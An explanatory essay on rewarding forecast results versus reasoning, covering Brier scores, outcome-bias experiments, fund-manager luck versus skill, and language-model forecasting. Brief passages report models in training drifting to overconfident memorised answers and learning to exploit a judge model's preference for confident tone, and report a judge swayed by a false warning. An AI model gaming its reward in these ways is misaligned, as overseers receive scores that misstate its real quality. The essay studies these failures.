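# Rewarding Results or Reasoning in Noisy Prediction: Markets, Economics and Forecasting

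## What is rewarded, and why noise matters

Forecasting means stating, before an event, how likely it is or how large some quantity will be. Investors forecast share prices, economists forecast growth and inflation, and political analysts forecast elections. Developers now train language models to make such forecasts too. Anyone who employs, ranks or trains forecasters needs to tell good predictions from bad ones. This is hard in these fields because chance strongly affects outcomes, so careful predictions often fail and careless ones often come true.

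Forecasters can be rewarded for their results, their reasoning, or both. An outcome reward depends only on the prediction and what later happened. Examples include a score for the accuracy of a stated probability and a bonus tied to a fund manager's excess return, which is the return on the investments minus the return on a chosen benchmark over the same period. A reasoning grade is a score that a person or a model gives to the evidence and argument behind a prediction. Graders often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model that assigns the grade is called a judge model. A hybrid reward combines the outcome with a reasoning grade.

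Scoring predictions by their outcomes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but over a short run outcomes mostly reflect luck. A grade of the reasoning is available on the day of the prediction and does not swing with luck. However, it depends on the grader's judgment, including the grader's habitual errors.

### Noise and the true chance

Noise here means the part of an outcome that nobody could have predicted from the information available at the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) expresses an event forecast as an estimate of P(Z = 1 | I), the probability that the event Z happens given I, everything the forecaster could have known before the decision. Nobody ever observes this true chance. Afterwards, we learn only whether Z happened, and if it did, its true chance could have been 90% or 20%.

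Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call an event's true chance of happening its hidden probability. They also note that comparable cases are often sparse. A US presidential election happens once every four years, each time in a different context, so a single result is weak evidence of the true chance, and other results to average with it accumulate slowly.

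### Scoring a stated probability

The standard way to score a probability, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not game, because he worried that they would study the scoring system instead of the weather. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for both answers, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score and gives it a range of 0 to 2. Some studies still use that version, so whether 0.3 is a good score depends on which formula was used.

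The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting P when the forecaster believes Q. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, in which case reporting anything other than Q raises the average penalty.

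Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the gap between report and outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes the chance is 52% would then expect a penalty of about 0.499 for saying 52% and 0.48 for saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating. Counting right and wrong calls also fails, since "52% up" and "90% up" get the same score.

Proper rules also differ in how they penalize errors. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It has no upper limit, so a forecaster who puts 0% on an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data is collected.

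Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence supports. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who quotes the historical frequency of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. For that reason, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim as sharpness subject to calibration. Forecasts are sharper when their probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness.

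### A stock with a 52% chance of rising

Three people forecast whether a stock will rise tomorrow, and its true chance of rising is 52%. An honest, well-informed forecaster says 52%, a rival says 90%, and a third person, who knows nothing about the stock, says 50%. Their Brier scores are as follows.

| Report | Score if the stock rises | Score if it falls | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.2304 | 0.2704 | 0.2496 |
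| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.3940 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

In any single round, the rival has a 52% chance of beating the honest forecaster, with a penalty of 0.01 against 0.2304. Anyone who judged the two on one day's trading would therefore pick the wrong one more often than not. On average, though, the rival does much worse, because its penalty of 0.81 in the rounds it loses outweighs its advantage in the rounds it wins.

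A few lines of algebra give the general result. If the true chance is p and the report is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting. It equals the squared gap between the report and the true chance, so it is zero only for an honest report. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses this expression to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. The rival's gap is 0.38, so its penalty is 0.38² = 0.1444, the difference between 0.394 and 0.2496.

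The second term, p(1 − p), is the contribution of noise, and no forecaster can get below it. It accounts for the honest forecaster's entire loss of 0.2496. On a question with a true chance of 95%, it would be only 0.0475. A low average score may therefore only mean that the questions were easy, which is why Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of questions.

How long the averages take to show depends heavily on the size of the mistake. The rival stays ahead only while the stock has risen in more than 71% of the rounds, and the chance of that falls to about 7% after ten independent rounds. After about 28 rounds, the expected gap between the two is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

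The person who says 50% is much harder to detect. The expected gap between their score and the honest forecaster's is 0.02², or 0.0004, so it takes about 10,000 rounds to reach the same threshold, or roughly 40 years at one forecast per trading day. Wild overconfidence shows up in outcomes within weeks, but it takes a very long time to distinguish a small real skill from none. The same problem applies to fund managers' track records.

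### How a reward changes a model

Rewards change a language model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible answer is. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is the key idea of policy gradient methods, which OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* introduces. The size of each shift depends on the score minus a baseline, such as an average of recent scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the baseline steadies the updates without changing their average direction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning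 from Human Feedback*, 2026). The original version also divides this difference by the spread of scores within the group, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows can push forecasts toward overconfidence even under a proper score.

Suppose a model in training gives two answers to the stock question, 52% and 90%, and the program compares their Brier scores without the division. When the stock rises, the update favors 90% with a strength proportional to 0.2204, and when it falls, the update favors 52% with a strength proportional to 0.5396. More than half of the updates go the wrong way, but these are smaller, so the average update still goes the right way. This kind of noise therefore makes learning slow and uneven, but the model still learns to prefer the better answer.

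That reassurance holds for questions the model has not seen. Developers usually train on a fixed set of past questions, often several times over, and a model gets the best possible Brier score on that set by memorizing the answers and predicting 100% or 0% each time. Lee and colleagues count this drift to extremes among the main risks of training on outcomes. They contrast forecasting with mathematics and programming, where a model can hardly reach the right answer without sound steps. A forecasting model can earn a high reward for a confident guess with no sound reasoning behind it.

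### Noise against bias

Grading the reasoning behind a prediction avoids the luck in its outcome but introduces bias, a systematic gap between the grade and the prediction's true quality. More grading does not remove this gap, because a grader who overrates long arguments will keep overrating them.

The two kinds of error can go into one comparison. Let s be the typical deviation of a single outcome reward from the value it would have on average, and let t be the same for a single grade: the grader's inconsistency from one case to the next. Let b be the grader's bias. If someone averages n independent cases to judge a forecaster, the expected squared error of the average is about

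- s²/n for outcome rewards, and
- t²/n + b² for reasoning grades.

Both follow from a textbook identity, that mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, records the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calling it completely trivial and yet extremely important. (Kahneman uses "noise" for unwanted differences between people judging the same case, which corresponds to t here and has nothing to do with the unpredictability of events.)

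Suppose the noise in outcomes is s = 1, the noise in grades is t = 0.2, and the grader's bias is b = 0.1. After ten cases the squared error is 0.1 for outcomes and 0.014 for grades. After a thousand cases it is 0.001 for outcomes but still just above 0.01 for grades, because b² does not shrink as cases are added. The two errors are equal when s²/n = t²/n + b², which gives n = (s² − t²)/b² = 0.96/0.01 = 96. Grades are therefore the better measure below about 96 cases, and outcomes are better above that.

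The crossover hardly depends on how consistent the grader is. A perfectly consistent grader (t = 0) would move it only from 96 to 100, while halving the bias would move it to 384. Someone who wants to improve a grading scheme should therefore focus more on the errors graders share than on each grader's consistency. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulation that replaces the grade with a market's probability estimate. The estimate works better than outcomes when there are few similar cases and worse when there are many. The more biased the estimate, the fewer cases it takes for outcomes to work better.

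Assuming that cases are independent makes outcomes look more reliable than they are. Shares fall together in a crash, and many economic indicators follow the same business cycle. If every pair of outcomes in a sample has a correlation of 0.01, the squared error of their average never drops below 0.01·s², however large the sample. With the numbers above, that limit is 0.01, the same as the grader's b², so the outcomes never catch up with the grader. A thousand stock picks from the same month provide much less information than a thousand independent cases, and only waiting for results from other months helps.

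Rewarding reasoning also introduces error, which may be more serious in training because b does not stay fixed. Part of b comes from the graders. People who know the outcome tend to rate the same decision higher after a good result than after a bad one. This is called outcome bias, and the usual remedy is outcome-blind grading, which hides the result from the grader. Another part comes from the written argument itself. Xu and colleagues caution that a coherent argument need not be faithful, since a model can reach conclusions that its own preceding steps do not support. Someone grading the text may then reward an argument that had little to do with the forecast.

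Training makes both problems worse. Suppose a judge model slightly overrates a confident tone. Confident answers then get slightly better grades, and the update makes them more frequent in the next batch. This can happen without the model intending it. If b rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training, the crossover falls from 96 cases to about 11, so a grade that was the better guide at the start can be the worse one by the end. Lambert regards such over-optimization as unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model, and treats the available remedies as ways to limit it. Human forecasters who want to please a boss can also learn what the boss overrates.

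Which reward works better is therefore mostly an empirical question, since s, t and b differ between fields and cannot be known in advance. Other questions are how strongly knowing the result affects people's judgment of a decision, how many years of returns it takes to recognize a good fund manager, and whether economists still report what they believe when only the best forecast wins a prize. In poker, where players can often calculate the odds of a hand, the question is how much luck a score can remove. A forecasting tournament could test whether people predict better when they are held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. For language models, the open questions are whether training on outcomes, market prices, graded reasoning or a combination gives better forecasts of events the model has not seen, and what the model learns to exploit in each case.

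## Experiments in which people judge decisions by their results

People who grade a prediction after the event usually know how it turned out. Experimenters can measure how much this knowledge changes the grade by showing people the same decision with different results. Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five such experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

A judge who knows less than the decision maker might reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey therefore gave participants all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the probability of each result. The result was then no evidence of the decision's quality, so any difference in ratings between good and bad results was outcome bias. Stating the probabilities also helped separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable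 than it was.

### Surgery, roulette and cards

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

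Across seven such pairs of medical cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Students rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs and gave equal ratings in 46%. Every student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the gap smaller.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether a decision's result should affect its rating. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had given higher ratings after successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

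A reader of a medical story may suspect that the physician overlooked something, so another 40 students judged gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and learns the gamble's result whichever he picks. The students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

| His choice | How the gamble came out | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
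| Gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |

People rated the same decision to gamble 14 points lower when the wheel stopped on a loss than when it stopped on a win. They even rated the safe choice lower when the gamble would have won, although the man received $200 either way.

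The bias also affected predictions of future performance, which matter when deciding which forecaster to keep. In another experiment, 29 students rated physicians' competence from 0 to 100 to guide future patients. The physicians only advised on the operation and hospital staff performed it, so a death could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of students who thought results should count. The remaining students still rated physicians 3.4 points higher after good results, a small but statistically significant difference.

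In the last experiment, the results led people to favor the worse decision maker. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A red card from the unknown deck suggests that it holds many red cards, so switching is sensible after a loss but a mistake after a win. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group did not change their minds.

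Baron and Hershey suspected that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. A death on the operating table, for example, would draw attention to the risk of surgery. To test this, they asked 41 students how important each argument was. The result shifted these ratings when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test. Attention therefore explains only part of the bias toward judging decisions by their results, which poker players call "resulting". Some participants seemed to treat luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others may have overextended the sensible rule of thumb that bad results often come from bad decisions.

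### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few for a good estimate of the effect's size. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each person saw only one version of the case, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

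The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. The corresponding gaps in the original study were 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing them because the designs differ. Raters also disagreed more after failures. For the physician's decision, the standard deviation of the ratings was 1.55 after a failure and 0.84 after a success.

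The replication also complicates the claim that people break their own rule when they judge by results. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether the outcome should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4 in all four groups. Only 44 people said it should not. They also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), but the size of that gap is uncertain with so few people. Most participants were following a rule they accepted, so telling them to be fair would probably not change their ratings.

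Other questions were added to find the source of the bias. People held the decision maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 against 5.51 out of 7) and thought others were more likely to choose the same way (4.04 against 3.78 out of 5). In an exploratory analysis, only the belief about what others would do helped explain the ratings, accounting for about 15% of the effect. The study used a single scenario. Because no group rated the decision without hearing a result, the study cannot show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

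*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a still larger survey of over 2,000 people, included the heart surgery case and found a similar gap, with average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. Its wording appears to have put the risk of death at 8% in the successful case and 2% in the failed one, which would mean that people gave the better decision the lower rating.

Experienced graders also judge decisions by their results. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Only the last sentence of each case, which gave the patient's outcome, differed between versions. Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, on a scale where 5 or below counts as insufficient. Most of the supervisors' written feedback was about the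 trainees' process, so a reader could easily have assumed that the scores reflected only the trainees' reasoning.

### When a result is evidence

The main objection is that graders outside the laboratory rarely know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey made this point in 1988 and called the missing knowledge "actor information". For example, an analyst may have noticed something in a company's accounts but left it out of the written report. A correct call is then some evidence of that unseen work. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, examined when judging by results is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, summarizes their criticism as a claim that research had failed to establish that such judgment is a bias.

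Courts face the same problem. The law review essay *Hindsight Evidence* discusses a US case, Sherrod v. Berry, in which a police officer shot a driver who, the officer said, seemed to reach for a weapon. Most of the appeals judges held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it at the time. The dissenters replied that this evidence could help the jury decide what movement the driver had made. The essay largely supports the dissenters, arguing that a result is relevant whenever it is more probable under one side's account than under the other's.

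Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that a result justifies:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the analyst is good ÷ chance of the result if the analyst is poor)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a good analyst is right 55% of the time and a poor one 50%, and an employer considers the two equally likely. One correct call multiplies even odds by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, so the employer's belief that the analyst is good should rise from 50% to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. One wrong call should lower it to 47.4%.

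Outcome bias is any change in judgment beyond what the outcome justifies. An employer who feels 70% sure that an analyst is skilled after a single correct call has reacted as if the analyst had made nine in a row. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants already knew everything relevant, so the outcome had a likelihood ratio of 1 and justified no change.

Lipshitz answered that Hershey and Baron's argument is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, a logical fallacy. Here the fallacy would be to reason that bad decisions tend to end badly, this one ended badly, and so it was probably bad. The criticism applies to anyone who ignores how often good decisions also end badly. Bayes' rule accounts for that frequency, which is so high in noisy fields that one result should hardly change anyone's opinion of the decision.

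### Language models that learn the result

There is less evidence on whether language models share the bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people.

In a related preregistered experiment, Nakayashiki tested whether a model draws the wrong lesson from bad luck. The test used 256 invented work tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%, so one more failure could not change which had the better record. In the key condition, an agent had picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model read about this run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous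 result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

Across 11 models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading that lesson. It did so only 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, although it still had the information that the better tool had just failed. The failure itself therefore did little harm until a model had turned it into advice. A lucky success by the worse tool had almost no comparable effect. In six models, the unlucky failure clearly affected the fresh session's choice. In the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any effect was below 10 percentage points.

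The objection about missing information applies here too, because a recent failure could be a sign of a current fault if readers don't know that failures are independent. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it included a statement that they were.

Nakayashiki also tried adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand. This reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%, so the instruction was only a partial remedy. The test measured lessons and later choices rather than grades, so the effect may differ in size for a judge model scoring forecasts.

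A hint about the verdict can also sway a judge model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge model that inspected a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. After a false warning from a supposed expert, it still gave the run a failing score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning.

A rubric for grading reasoning can also depend on results. *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores a forecaster's reasoning partly by counting the events it identified that proved important in hindsight. That measure gives no credit for properly weighing a serious risk that never materialized.

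### Hiding the result from the grader

A grader who knows the result is in effect rewarding the outcome. The Dutch supervisors' scores differed by about one point between good and bad outcomes. If the two outcomes are equally likely, luck alone adds noise with a standard deviation of half a point to each score. The grader's biases also affect the score, so the reward has the weaknesses of both outcome-based and reasoning-based grading.

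Showing a grader the outcome is also a poor way to reward results. The Brier score penalizes a confident miss heavily, but a grader who is impressed by correct calls may never impose that penalty. A reward designer who wants results to count would do better to score them separately with a proper scoring rule, then add that score, with a chosen weight, to an outcome-blind grade. Some developers already train forecasting models with an outcome-blind rubric.

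Hiding the result from people is easy if they grade before the event. It is harder to hide from judge models that grade past events, because their training data may include the outcome. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) dealt with a similar risk in tests on past market data by removing dates and anything that identified the events.

Blind grading discards the information that results carry. One correct call should raise the employer's belief that a forecaster is skilled only from 50% to 52.4%, but after 100 independent calls, 55 of them correct, that belief should be about 62%. Blind grading loses the most information when forecasters keep much of their evidence to themselves, so it works better if they must write down what they relied on.

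A grader's mistakes are also harder to notice without results. Chang and colleagues had three judge models grade the reasoning behind investment decisions on a five-level scale before any returns were known. They planted 50 correct but very short arguments among the samples, and these scored 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones. The judges agreed well with one another overall, so agreement did not rule out a shared preference for length.

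Planted examples reveal only the errors that someone thought to test for. Returns could reveal others, for instance if arguments with low grades were as profitable as those with high grades. An organization can get most of this benefit by recording blind grades first and comparing them with results later, across many cases. It can then correct the rubric without letting any single result change the grade of the decision behind it.

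## Fund managers and stock predictions: how much a track record shows

Even a long track record is weak evidence of a fund manager's skill, although fund managers should be among the easiest forecasters to judge by results, since their records are public and often go back decades. The evidence is weak because investors' own trading removes most of what would otherwise be predictable about share prices.

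Suppose a share trades at $100 and many investors learn that it will soon be worth $110. Their buying raises the price to nearly $110. Anyone who reaches the same conclusion later will be right about the company but earn almost nothing by buying the share. From then on, the price moves mainly in response to news that nobody has yet.

### Why share prices are hard to predict

In 1970, the economist Eugene Fama gave this idea its standard form, the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect the available information. The weak version covers only past prices, the semi-strong version covers all public information, and the strong version covers private information too. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, credit Fama's essay with introducing fund performance as a test of the semi-strong version. If that version is true, managers who use only public information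 can't expect to earn more than the normal return for the risks they take.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that prices cannot be perfectly efficient if information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, investors who paid for research would earn nothing from it and would stop. Prices would then no longer reflect what research uncovers, and research would become profitable again. They therefore proposed a balance in which prices only partly reflect what informed investors know, and those investors recover the cost of their research by trading on the remaining mispricing.

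An edge that is cheap to find and easy to see will therefore not last, because other investors copy it until it is no longer profitable. Any edges that survive tend to be small, expensive to find or secret.

A 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu measured how much predictability is left in stock returns, using more than 900 possible predictors. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of the study, reports the results as out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in returns that a model explains in data it was not fitted to. An ordinary linear model with all the predictors had a negative R², meaning its forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast. Simplified linear models explained about 0.26% of the variation in monthly returns, and decision trees and neural networks explained 0.33–0.40%.

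If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves centered on zero, the chance of getting the direction right is 1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π. This is 52.0% for an R² of 0.40% and 51.6% for an R² of 0.26%. The stock with a 52% chance of rising is therefore a realistic example of what a good model can find.

More recent tests of language models also suggest that public news adds little. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran trading agents through a past rally, bear market and crash in US markets. The agents bought the stocks with the most positive news, yet they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines.

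Company earnings seem easier to predict. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. That does not make share prices equally predictable, because they already reflect the earnings investors expect.

### How long a record must be

The usual test of a track record compares the average excess return with its standard error. Let α be a manager's average excess return per year and σ its standard deviation from year to year. The ratio α/σ is called the information ratio. After T years the standard error of the average is σ/√T, so the t-statistic is

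t = α ÷ (σ/√T) = information ratio × √T.

By convention, a t-statistic of 2 counts as evidence of skill. A manager who beats the benchmark by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5, which many investors would consider good. This manager needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and a manager with a ratio of 0.2 needs 100 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a manager whose expected t-statistic is 2 after 16 years still has about a 50% chance of falling short of 2 through bad luck. To have an 80% chance of reaching 2, the manager needs an expected t-statistic of about 2.84, which takes about 32 years.

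| Information ratio | Years to an expected t of 2 | Years to an 80% chance of passing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |

Checking returns more often does not shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck. Monthly data provide 12 times as many observations as annual data, which raises the t-statistic by a factor of √12, but the ratio of the average return to its standard deviation is smaller by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

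A track record is more informative when it contains more independent bets. An investor who wins 52% of even-money $1 bets gains 4 cents per bet on average, with a standard deviation of about $1. The t-statistic after n bets is 0.04 × √n, which reaches 2 after 2,500 bets. That takes about 200 years at one bet a month and about two years at 100 independent bets a month. A firm that makes thousands of small, unrelated trades can therefore learn from its results far sooner than a manager who holds a few dozen shares for years.

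Detecting the same skill by Brier score takes four times as many cases, the 10,000 calculated earlier. The forecaster who says 52% gets a better score than the one who says 50% only if the stock rises more than 51% of the time. The true rate of 52% is two points above 50% but only one point above 51%, and halving a gap quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it.

Forecasting contests outside finance have the same difficulty. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. That lead is about 0.08 standard errors, so confirming a real gap of that size would take roughly 600 times as many questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, a statistically significant gap.

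These calculations also assume that the investor chose the manager before looking at the record, but investors usually look at many records and pick the best. Out of 3,156 managers with no skill, about 72 would have a t-statistic above 2 by luck.

### Luck and skill among 3,156 funds

Fama and French (2010) studied that many funds in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. A single record may be too short to judge one manager, but thousands of records together can show whether some managers have skill. The economist Cochrane explains in notes on the study that luck alone should spread the funds' average returns by an amount that depends on how much returns vary over time. Any extra spread must come from differences in skill.

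Fama and French used US stock funds from January 1984 to September 2006 and left out index funds, which simply track the market. For each fund, they estimated the equation

R − R_f = α + b(R_M − R_f) + s·SMB + h·HML + e.

R is the fund's monthly return, R_f is the return on Treasury bills and R_M is the return on the stock market. SMB is the return on small companies minus that on big ones. HML is the return on value stocks, which are cheap relative to the companies' book value, minus that on expensive growth stocks. The slopes b, s and h are the fund's exposures, which measure how much its return moved with the market, SMB and HML, and e is the remaining monthly variation. Alpha (α) is the fund's average return minus that of a mix of passive investments with the same exposures.

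They then simulated a world in which every fund's true alpha was zero:

1. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns.
2. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the sample, so some months appeared several times and others not at all. Every fund got the same months, which preserved the tendency of funds to do well or badly together.
3. They estimated each fund's alpha and t-statistic again from these months.
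4. They repeated the second and third steps 10,000 times and compared the simulated t-statistics with the real ones.

| Position among the funds | Simulated average (luck alone) | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

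Fama and French simulated fund returns as if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs, with luck accounting for the differences between them. After fees, nearly the whole distribution of actual results was worse than the simulated one. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the sample, but about 90% of the simulations produced a better 90th percentile, so Fama and French conclude that most of these managers were lucky. Only the top 3% did about as well as the simulated funds. This group probably includes some truly skilled managers, but their returns don't distinguish them from the lucky ones. Fama and French expected the group as a whole to do about as well in future as cheap index funds.

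Before fees, there is more evidence of both good and bad skill. The results fit best if true alpha has a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year across funds. The standard error of a single fund's estimated alpha averaged 3.4% a year, and the average fund had a little over nine years of returns. These numbers imply that skill accounts for 1.25²/(1.25² + 3.4²), or about 12%, of the variance in measured alphas. An investor who sees a measured alpha of 5% a year should therefore expect a true alpha of only about 0.6% before fees, which is less than the average fund's fees of about 1.3% a year.

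One-year rankings contain even less information. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites Cornell's estimate that random noise causes about 92% of the variation in performance between funds.

Low returns after fees do not rule out skill. In a model by Berk and Green, investors put money into a skilled manager's fund until the costs of its larger size cancel the manager's advantage, leaving investors with an alpha of zero. Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions because most of the funds they studied seem to have had negative alpha after costs.

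### The dispute over the simulation

Four years earlier, Kosowski and colleagues had used a similar simulation and found many skilled managers. In more than 99% of their runs, the simulated fund at the 95th percentile did worse than the actual fund at that percentile. However, they drew random months separately for each fund, so the simulated funds moved together less than real funds do. When Fama and French applied their own method to the same years, 1975 to 2002, the figure fell to 82% with Kosowski and colleagues' rules for choosing funds and 68% with Fama and French's rules. The earlier period also seems to have contained more skill, or more errors in the data.

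Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on data in which they knew which funds had skill. They removed all alpha from real fund returns, then gave 5% of funds an information ratio of 0.75. In tests based on 1984 to 1988, Fama and French's method detected that some funds had skill at most 15% of the time. When no fund had any skill, Kosowski and colleagues' method still reported some in 8.5% to 23.2% of trials, depending on the percentile examined, although the false alarm rate should have been 5%.

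Fama and French's method missed skill because of funds with short histories. A fund with 23 months of returns might appear in a simulation with only 11, and so few months can produce enormous t-statistics by chance. This exaggerated the effect of luck, so real successes no longer stood out. Harvey and Liu propose either requiring 60 months of data or dropping simulated funds with implausible results. With these corrections, the evidence for skill falls between that of the two earlier studies. The same flaw may also have made the 1.25% estimate of the spread in skill too low.

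Experts using nearly the same decades of data have disagreed about whether any fund managers are skilled, and it is even harder to identify a particular skilled manager from returns alone.

### Ten language models trade for six weeks

Public contests between language models have much shorter records. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes one in which ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index on live market data for six weeks, starting in April 2026. Returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. Grok made about 200 trades, Qwen between 500 and 800, and DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini more than 1,000 each.

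Over six weeks, or 0.115 years, an excellent trader with an information ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.34, the square root of 0.115. An expected t-statistic of 2 would require an information ratio of about 6.

Luck could easily have produced the whole spread. Among ten unskilled traders with equally volatile accounts, the best and worst results differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average. The actual gap was 25 points, which luck alone would typically produce if the standard deviation were 8.1 points over six weeks, or about 24% a year. Accounts that trade currencies with borrowed money can easily be that volatile. With that volatility and no skill, the chance that at least one of the ten would gain 9.9% or more is about 69%.

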